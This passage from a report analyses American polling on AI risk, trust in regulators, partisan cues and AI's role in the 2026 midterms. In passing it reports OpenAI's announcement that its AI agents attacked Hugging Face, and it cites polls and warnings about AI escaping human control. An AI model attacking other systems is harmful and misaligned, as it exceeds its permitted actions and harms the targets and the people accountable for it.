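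Pew found that the same proportion, 67%, had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Democrats were again more skeptical than Republicans, even though they usually trust government more with regulation. Respondents were probably thinking of the administration in office rather than government in general.

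Another advocacy group, Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked about the Trump administration by name. For its *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), pollsters asked 1,800 people in December 2025 how much they trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. They had already asked whether the administration was too close to "Big Tech" and who gained most from its AI policies, which could easily have encouraged distrust. Even so, 55% answered "not a lot" or "not at all", fewer than the two-thirds who expressed doubt to CBS and Pew. Naming Trump may have reassured some Republicans, or the other pollsters' questions may have been harder to answer positively.

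People were not much more confident in the companies. Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in them to develop AI responsibly. In the May CBS poll, 78% thought AI developers were trying to give themselves more power. But only 26% in Politico's September poll dismissed the industry leaders' warnings about the end of humanity as a marketing stunt. Trump and Vance had questioned the executives' motives, but most people apparently thought companies could be self-interested and still be telling the truth about the danger.

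### State or federal rules

Most of these pollsters asked about "the government" or "the federal government", so their results show demand for regulation but not who respondents think should write it. A person who told ABC that the federal government was doing too little might want Congress to pass a single national law, or might equally want Washington to stop blocking the states.

The December 2025 Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters to choose who should oversee AI. The technology industry drew 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten voters wanted no regulation. The margin of error was 3 points, so the top three were effectively tied. Congress and the president together drew 35%, giving federal officials a modest lead over the states.

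The industry's share seems surprisingly large given how little people trust it, possibly because the poll gave voters who distrusted politicians no other option. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey offered more options, and respondents' top choices were international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations, with technology companies fourth. If people do prefer independent experts, that should help proposals for outside audits, though the institute has an interest in finding that preference.

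Neither survey measured opinion on preemption. A voter who wants Congress to oversee AI could still object to a federal law that overrides California's rules (ceiling preemption), and one who prefers state oversight might accept a strong national standard if states could go further (floor preemption). The Fox News result therefore doesn't support politicians' claims that the public favors one form over the other.

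## What raises and lowers public concern

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and, on some measures, again between 2025 and the spring of 2026. The Hugging Face attack and the president's "hoax" posts came later, so they cannot explain either rise. It is harder to tell whether concern changed after those events. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare and that most surveys provide only a snapshot.

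### Questions repeated in the same words

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults.

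The December 2022 survey came two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next eight months, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time, while well-known researchers called for a pause and warned of human extinction. Journalists covered all of this heavily. Any of these could have caused the jump, and there is no way to separate their effects using Pew's numbers.

Other pollsters found a second rise. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% between 2025 and 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in Quinnipiac University polls, the share who think AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025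 to 55% in March 2026.

Pew's series may have missed this because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 has no way to register that they have become more worried. But all three pollsters found growing pessimism about jobs:

- The share who told Pew that AI would mean fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.
- Gallup's equivalent figure rose from 73% to 79% in a year, and Quinnipiac's from 56% to 70%.
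- The share of employed people who feared that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30% between April 2025 and March 2026, in a series from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

So the second rise probably had more to do with work than with losing control of AI.

The Sentience Institute's survey on AI, morality and sentience (AIMS) is more relevant to control but less useful for timing. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses the survey's 2023 data as a baseline for perceived risk and trust. Comparing later opinion with that baseline cannot separate the effect of the summer of 2026 from the effect of the three years before it.

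### Why the "too fast" polls do not form a trend

In 2026 the share of Americans who said AI was moving too fast was about 60% in a January poll, 63% in February, 71% in May and 64% in a poll published in October. These figures come from four pollsters who asked different questions, so the rise until May and the later drop may not reflect changes in public concern.

The January Fox News question, as quoted in *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026), was about the "use of AI", while the other questions were about the pace of its development or advance. Someone might think schools are adopting chatbots too quickly without having any opinion on how fast OpenAI improves its models. Fox News surveyed voters, whereas the other pollsters surveyed adults or adult citizens.

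The polls also differ in how many people gave no opinion, the same problem that made the Pew Research Center and AP-NORC figures hard to compare. Almost everyone gave an opinion in the January poll, which RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in more detail, and everyone did in the early May poll by YouGov (2026). The last column below excludes people who gave no opinion.

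| Pollster and interview dates | "Too fast" or "too quickly" | No opinion | "Too fast" among people with an opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, January | 59% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 1% | 65% |

When undecided respondents are excluded, concern peaks in February rather than May. YouGov's two May polls show most clearly why the figures shouldn't be joined into a trend. Over three weeks, concern rose by 3 points among people with an opinion, even though the headline number fell by 6. YouGov describes the two questions only as "similar".

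### Reported incidents

YouGov reported its results from the start of June and from late July in the same words, so these make a fair comparison. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and YouGov (2026) interviewed 1,559 adult citizens from July 25 to 27. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly went from 65% to 63%. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, assuming that the earlier one was of similar size, so the margin for the change between them is:

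√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

The true change could therefore have been anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a large immediate reaction to the attack is unlikely. Many people may not have heard of it within four days, and those who had would have learned of a data breach that injured nobody. People who already thought AI was moving too quickly had no stronger answer to give on this question.

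Public fear of losing control of AI arose without an incident. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilization. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, almost a year before the attack, 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people ultimately could not control.

An incident may have most of its effect on public concern later, when a prominent person cites it. Amodei's September essay and Newsom's order both cited recent attacks by AI agents to argue for action. If so, a poll taken four days after the news would miss most of that effect, and a poll taken in September would mix it with the effect of the warnings.

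### Warnings from developers and scientists

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings about AI change people's views. Their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it already causes, such as bias, or emphasized its benefits. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in participants' answers afterwards was due to the headlines.

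Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. Critics of Amodei and others had argued that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as discrimination. The experiments are good evidence against that claim, at least for the public, but they can't rule out that such talk distracts legislators, who have limited time in each session.

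The experiments are also limited evidence about September 2026. Participants answered soon after reading the headlines, so the effect may fade within days. They also saw no rebuttal, whereas Americans that September heard Amodei's warning and the president's denial within 48 hours of each other.

The polls from that month seem to disagree about whether concern rose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 53% answered "more harm than good", 2 points below the March level. That question is the best test of the whole period because its wording was the same before and after both the attack and the warnings, and the answers barely changed. But the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, describes a rapid rise.

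Both polls could be right. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and a person can become more afraid of rogue AI without expecting it to make their daily life worse. YouGov asked how serious the risks are, which is closer to what Amodei and Coxon were warning about. The warnings may plausibly have made people take the danger more seriously without making them any more negative about AI in general. The evidence for this would be much stronger if pollsters had asked an identically worded question about loss of control in June and September.

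Survey findings suggest that the public does not simply absorb its fears from the AI industry. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which voters thought risks to society were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. If voters had only been repeating the experts, the two groups should have been about equally worried. The public also worries about a somewhat different thing. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said autonomous AI agents.

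### News and film

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments used news headlines, so they are also evidence that coverage can raise concern. Outside an experiment, the effect of news is hard to separate from the effect of the events and warnings it covers. The jump in concern that Pew measured in 2023 coincided with a surge in stories about AI, but there were so many stories because ChatGPT was new and scientists were warning about AI.

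Films can help explain why people picture loss of control as killer robots. Both Senator Kennedy and Theusch, the truck driver, brought up *The Terminator*. But that film came out in 1984, so it doesn't explain why more people were concerned in 2023 than in 2022.

A new film could in principle change public concern. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans after the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* came out in 2004. People who had seen it were more worried about climate change than people who had not, though some may have gone because they were already interested in the subject. Only about one adult in ten had seen it, so even a real effect on viewers could hardly have changed national opinion.

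### Does using AI lower worry?

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that in Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. The reporter, David Brancaccio, suggested that people might come to trust AI as they become familiar with it, or that technology enthusiasts might be optimists to begin with, but said he couldn't tell which from the data.

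Other surveys also find that people who use AI more tend to view it less negatively, but the size of the difference varies. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that in early 2026, 34% of heavy users took a negative view of AI, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), about six in ten people who had never used AI expected it to affect society mostly or entirely negatively, compared with 47% of all adults. The difference almost disappears in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which half of all respondents and 48% of daily users were worried about AI.

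The Annenberg figures fit self-selection slightly better than the idea that using AI reassures people. If each bit of experience were reassuring, light users would be calmer than people who have never tried AI, and they are not. This pattern would appear if people who already liked AI chose to use it constantly. But AI may become reassuring only once someone relies on it daily.

Heavy AI users are less negative than other people, and the gap may be even wider among people of the same age. In December 2025 Fox News found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI at least monthly, so heavy users are probably younger than average. Young adults are also the most negative age group, at 53% in the Annenberg survey compared with 32% of people over 65. Their age should therefore make heavy users more negative as a group.

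Anger about AI has grown even as more people use it. Rutgers found that between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Use may still have a calming effect that is too small to notice. If use caused the entire 12-point gap in negative views between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey, and all the new users became heavy ones, the 22-point rise in use would lower negative views by less than 3 points (22% of 12). Job fears could easily offset that.

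If using AI makes people less concerned about it, greater knowledge seems unlikely to be the reason. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right and the public as a whole got 48%, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics.

A proper test of whether using AI changes people's opinions of it would give randomly chosen people a reason to use it, then compare their opinions with everyone else's some months later. Job requirements allow a rougher test, since 31% of workers told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI. Those workers did not choose AI out of enthusiasm, so comparing them with similar workers who are not required to use it would remove some of the self-selection. But workers required to use AI might also have more reason to fear for their jobs.

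### How party cues work

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or expert that people use to form an opinion. Few voters have time to study AI safety, so a Republican who trusts Trump might reasonably take his view as a guide. A cue influences only voters who hear it, trust its source and don't already hold a firm opinion. John Zaller argues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that the most attentive voters in both parties move together when party leaders agree, but are the first to split when leaders disagree, because they hear what their own side thinks.

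Because Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on some issues, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), could truthfully tell some survey respondents that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans and people who approved of Trump tended to follow him in either direction, and so did people who knew little about politics. The last result looks like the opposite of Zaller's, but everyone in an experiment hears the cue. In ordinary life, people who ignore politics might never learn that Trump called the danger a hoax.

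YouGov's spring poll asked respondents to judge statements about AI adapted from Pope Leo XIV, AI executives and critics, without saying who had made them. People with favorable and unfavorable views of the pope agreed with his statements at similar rates. Only 22% agreed with researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence. YouGov could have measured the effect of the speakers' names by showing them to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves' answers.

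### The climate comparison

Climate change is the standard example of an issue that party leaders polarized. In the late 1990s, roughly half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about four in ten Republicans.

In the fall of 1997, before the Kyoto climate conference, the Clinton administration campaigned for action on climate change, while conservatives and industry groups campaigned against it. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after these campaigns. In a paper published in 2000, they reported that national averages had hardly moved, because strong Democrats had shifted toward Clinton's view while strong Republicans had shifted away from it. A flat national average can therefore hide a growing partisan split, so Quinnipiac's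 53% is not very reassuring.

*Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) compared possible causes of public concern about climate change, using 74 surveys from nine years. Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect on national opinion, and publicizing scientific findings had very little. If concern about AI follows the same pattern, incidents and expert reports will matter much less than how party leaders respond to them.

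AI differs from climate change in ways that should slow polarization. The heads of the largest AI developers have asked Congress for regulation, which oil companies mostly did not do. Republican leaders are also divided. A dozen or more Republicans in Congress distanced themselves from the word "hoax", and The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* describes Republican donors who feared that Trump's posts would lose the party seats. Republican voters who looked to the party for guidance that month would have found different answers.

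Trump's position also shifted. He signed a safety accord 15 days after the posts and later created a body to advise on AI rules. If Barber and Pope are right, his most loyal supporters could accept that shift too.

But his posts also tied AI to the partisan divide over climate by comparing the warnings to a "Global Warming Scam" and blaming Democrats for them. The two issues were already becoming linked through data centers. In a 2025 poll, the parties were 13 points apart on AI's effect on the environment, the smallest gap for any industry in the poll, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. By September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, according to an Associated Press poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll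 Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. If both polls measured concern in the same way, the gap roughly doubled, mostly because the share of Democrats who were concerned rose from about half in 2025.

### Did the "hoax" posts polarize the issue?

If Trump's posts worked as a cue, Republicans should have become less worried after September 14, Democrats might have become more worried in reaction, and the gap between them should have widened. The gap was wider in the autumn than in the spring, but much of the widening seems to have happened before he posted anything.

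YouGov's repeated question is the best evidence. In early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late July, the figures were 68% and 56%. The 10-point drop among Republicans is probably real but could be a fluke, since the margin of error for that change is about 8 points if Republicans made up a third of each sample. The drop came seven weeks before the posts. AP-NORC's 54% for Republicans in late September is almost the same as YouGov's July figure. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that the posts caused another large drop in Republican concern about the pace of AI.

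The Rutgers researchers found an even earlier shift. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. Between the surveys, Trump returned to office and made AI a national priority, and many technology executives courted him. Voters may have started to think of AI as his project well before anyone asked him about extinction. Bevan wrote as recently as February 2026 that AI was not yet a partisan issue, but in April, according to Fox News, 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably.

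Results on loss of control itself are easy to misread, because pollsters changed their questions:

- In a Fox News poll that ended on March 2, 58% of Republicans and 61% of MAGA supporters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters (Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*).
- In another spring survey, YouGov found that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%, that a technology would end the human race.
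- In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans told ABC News and its partners that there was a high risk of AI causing human extinction.

The Fox News, ABC and YouGov polls cannot be soundly compared, because being controlled by AI is not the same as extinction, and YouGov did not ask specifically about AI. Comparing only the Fox News and ABC polls would suggest that Trump had reversed his party's views. Comparing the October result with YouGov's spring survey would suggest that an existing gap had widened modestly, from 9 points to 16.

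Politico's survey came too early to settle whether Trump's posts widened the gap in concern between Harris and Trump voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) dates the survey's interviews to September 13 through 15, so some respondents had answered before Trump posted, and few of the others can have had time to absorb what he wrote. The survey is more useful as a baseline. It found a gap of about 10 points on whether AI could destroy humanity. If Politico repeats that question in the same words and the gap has grown a lot, the case that the posts widened it will be much stronger.

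In YouGov's poll of September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap could have formed that week because Republicans listened to Trump or Democrats listened to Amodei, or it could have existed all summer. The posts probably reinforced a division that was already forming. They had not made AI as partisan as climate change, since about half of Republicans still wanted slower development and more regulation.

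### Claims of manufactured opinion

Some people on each side of the AI risk debate think the other side's supporters have been manipulated. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would benefit it. In September 2026, Trump blamed the Democrats for the public's fear. Opponents of Sacks and Trump think the AI industry is paying to keep the public calm.

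There is some evidence that organized campaigns contribute to public alarm. Developers and advocacy groups publicize the danger, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that this can raise concern. Advocates also study persuasion. For example, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that the Future of Life Institute published, has a section called "Information & Influence". However, campaigns for many other causes do the same, and persuasion is deceptive only if the claim is false or the persuader doesn't believe it.

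The theory also explains too little. Most of the growth in concern since 2025 seems to have been about jobs, and people can form that opinion from their own work. Birnbaum notes that public fears match warnings from people in the industry, including Amodei's prediction of an "unusually painful" disruption to employment, but they would match just as closely if Amodei and the public had each noticed the same thing. People can also see higher electricity costs on their bills without hearing about them from an advocacy group. In a poll cited by RealClearPolling, 29% named those costs as their biggest concern about AI's growth, ahead of job losses at 21%.

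The evidence of organized efforts to keep the public calm is mostly about money. According to Birnbaum, AI billionaires including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections by March 2026, to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Four technology companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, so they had an interest in the public staying calm.

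The industry's spending did not stop negative opinions of AI from growing, though they might have grown faster without it. The money may never have been meant to change public opinion. Because few voters rank AI among their top issues, it is probably cheaper to influence the legislators who would write the rules than to reassure 250 million adults.

Both theories treat the industry as one actor, but even leaders within OpenAI have supported different positions. Its president, Brockman, helped fund the campaign for light regulation. Six months later, its chief executive, Altman, publicly agreed that AI was dangerous enough to slow down.

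## AI in the 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Many of their candidates had campaigned against data centers, and most voters told exit pollsters that AI would do more harm than good. But voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran, and the AI industry's campaign ads often avoided AI.

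### The two networks

Two rival networks of super PACs campaigned over AI policy. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must report its finances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national framework for AI. Its affiliated nonprofit urged Congress to adopt the White House's March framework, which would preempt state laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Public First, which supports stricter rules, started months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who had criticized the three-year freeze on state laws, leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a Republican.

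*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces both networks' money through FEC filings. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their total spending and their results just after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
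| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic, plus donors whose names its nonprofit can keep private |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
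| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's nonprofit raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not go toward elections. Calling Public First's advertisements Anthropic's is therefore misleading, although a restricted gift can still help indirectly by covering other costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

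Public First's total is hard to check. The filings Koltai examined show about $24 million moving from its nonprofit to its super PACs. The rest may include money from other donors and gifts to outside groups. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* mentions one such gift, $3 million for a committee supporting Scott Wiener.

Leading the Future won with 41 of its 48 candidates and Public First with 10 of its 17, but Leading the Future's record mostly reflects how it chose its candidates, many of whom were in safe seats. Several of its riskier candidates lost, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, for whom it and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million. Carson said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). A simpler explanation is that about six in ten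 South Carolina voters thought she lacked the experience to serve (Global News, *Here’s how Trump and Republicans lost the U.S. midterms*, 2026).

Sledge calculated that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. That may partly explain the spending pattern, but primaries are also a sensible place to spend because few people vote in them and the winner in a safe district is almost sure to reach Congress.

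### Advertisements that left out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and found that the networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA", and another calling Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience.

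Leading the Future planned from the start to run ads on issues other than AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that the group was copying the cryptocurrency industry, which in 2024 ran ads about whatever mattered to voters without mentioning its own interests. This is a reasonable way to win support in Congress, but a candidate's victory after such ads is almost no evidence of what voters think of AI.

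It also doesn't guarantee that the candidates will cooperate. The group spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he ended up supporting state AI regulation. McAdams, one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won.

### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 23 Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. He was one of the few candidates anywhere to campaign mainly on AI safety. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, his platform included independent safety tests for frontier models, mandatory reporting and plans for a possible kill switch.

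Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. It attacked him for working at Palantir, a data company with federal immigration contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. These are good lines of attack in a Democratic primary, but they are unrelated to whether the state should regulate frontier models. The group apparently did not expect to beat him by defending its own position on AI.

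AI safety groups spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, including more than $13 million from Public First's Democratic arm. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so outside spending on the two sides was closer to even than the AI money alone suggests. Lasher also had endorsements from Governor Kathy Hochul, his former boss, and Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Lasher won by about 39% to 35%.

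It is hard to say how the spending affected the race. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, perhaps because the attacks made him famous. Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%. Bores was nine points behind in an April poll, but the candidates were within four points of each other in May polls, and Bores led in some of them. He then lost by about four points, so there is no sign that late spending by either side moved many votes.

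Bores, a well-funded candidate known for AI safety, lost a Democratic primary in a wealthy, liberal district, but the result doesn't show that voters there rejected AI regulation. Lasher, the winner, supported a national moratorium on data center construction and promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either AI company. The primary also came before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't show how Bores's message would have done in the autumn. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, who like Bores had written a state AI bill, easily won his primary after defying the White House on AI.

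Leading the Future may have cared less about this one seat than about frightening other politicians. Transformer compares its campaign to the crypto industry's 2024 campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which cost more than $40 million. If the aim was to frighten politicians, it seems to have mostly failed. Governors and members of Congress from both parties took up AI safety within three months, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. However, there would be no record of any legislators who decided not to introduce a bill.

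### How data centers entered state races

A large data center can use as much electricity as a city. The local utility may have to build power plants and lines to supply it, and state regulators decide how much of the cost other customers pay. Local governments decide whether the data center can be built. Data centers therefore gave candidates for state and local office an AI issue that they could influence in office and that voters could see in their monthly electricity bills.

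Opposition to data centers rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% in the summer, according to polling cited in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 66% opposed new data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% of voters told NBC News on Election Day that they would oppose a data center in their own community. This question may have drawn more opposition because it asked about the respondent's own community.

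In Ohio, Brown returned to the Senate by beating the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. Brown attacked data centers throughout the campaign, and environmentalists said Husted lost because of his votes for tax breaks for data center developers. Environmentalists had an interest in saying so, which makes an earlier warning from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee better evidence. The committee said that year that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

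In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but late in the race he said it would stop issuing permits for data centers. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and won with a promise of a real moratorium. But most Texas voters also said that inflation had caused them moderate or severe hardship, which would have hurt any Republican governor that year.

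Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat, won a House seat in Wisconsin after campaigning against data centers, but that issue may not explain her win. A Marquette poll before the election found strong opposition to data centers in the state, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

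Local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters could vote on data centers without also choosing a party. Free Press Journal counts 41 measures to restrict data centers in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. That record is remarkable, but organizers presumably put these measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the results exaggerate how a typical town would vote.

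### Whether the opposition extends to loss of control

In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 adults about data centers and let them explain their opposition in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a large scale. Some of that 13% may be thinking of loss of control, but it clearly doesn't drive most of the opposition.

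CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. A candidate who attacks AI companies over electricity bills may therefore reach voters who would also support audits and incident reports.

But a politician can satisfy most of that audience without writing any rules for frontier models. A construction moratorium might slow AI development by limiting the supply of computing power, unless companies built elsewhere. Like the governors' data center standards, though, it would not make developers control their models better.

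The backlash could also help safety laws indirectly, by making legislators less afraid of the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said in a story carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would worry more about being on the wrong side of voters than about pro-AI spending. This is plausible, especially after Leading the Future's losses, but worrying about voters gives legislators a reason to oppose AI companies in general. A developer's endorsement of a particular safety law could even make the law look suspicious to voters who dislike the developer.

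### How much AI counted in the vote

In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Times Leader's *Trump’s economic policies to blame, The AP Voter Poll shows*. A slim majority called corruption crucial, and about half said the same of high prices.

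In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue crucial and another 33% called it a major factor, or 56% in total. News outlets disagree about what the question covered. Nazzaro and Frazin say it was about data centers, while Free Press Journal says "AI and data centers". If it was only about data centers, the 56% is very little evidence of how voters feel about frontier models. CBS also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. These results are weaker confirmation of one another than they seem, because CBS and NBC helped sponsor the AP survey and may have used some of the same interviews.

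These results also don't show that AI's salience has risen sharply since the spring, when 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The spring question limited voters to two issues, whereas voters in an exit poll can call every issue crucial. In the AP survey, about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, far more than the 56% in NBC's poll.

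Democrats won the House vote by 56% to 42%, the largest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). To produce the whole 14-point margin, AI would have had to make 7% of all voters switch from Republicans to Democrats, since each switch changes the margin by two votes. That is more than a quarter of the 25% who called AI crucial, and many of those people would have voted for Democrats anyway.

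AI could easily have decided some individual seats, though. If one in 50 of the voters who called it crucial switched their vote because of it, the margin would move by a percentage point. In Tennessee, Democrat Victoria Broderick won a House seat by about 280 votes, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Almost any issue voters cared about could have decided that race.

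The August survey supports a modest effect. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't establish that the issue changed their votes, because people who already liked a Democratic candidate may have adopted the candidate's view of data centers. CBS found that most Republicans also opposed having a data center nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

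Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, Free Press Journal reports. The AP survey suggests the opposite, since about two-thirds of voters said that Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and around eight in ten of those voters voted for Democrats.

### The results for AI law

Two well-known supporters of state regulation won House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's AI law and made his record on AI central to his campaign. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, was re-elected after narrowly winning a primary in which a Public First group spent more than $1.6 million to support her. Democrats have enough votes to pass a bill in the House, but they are four short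 of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

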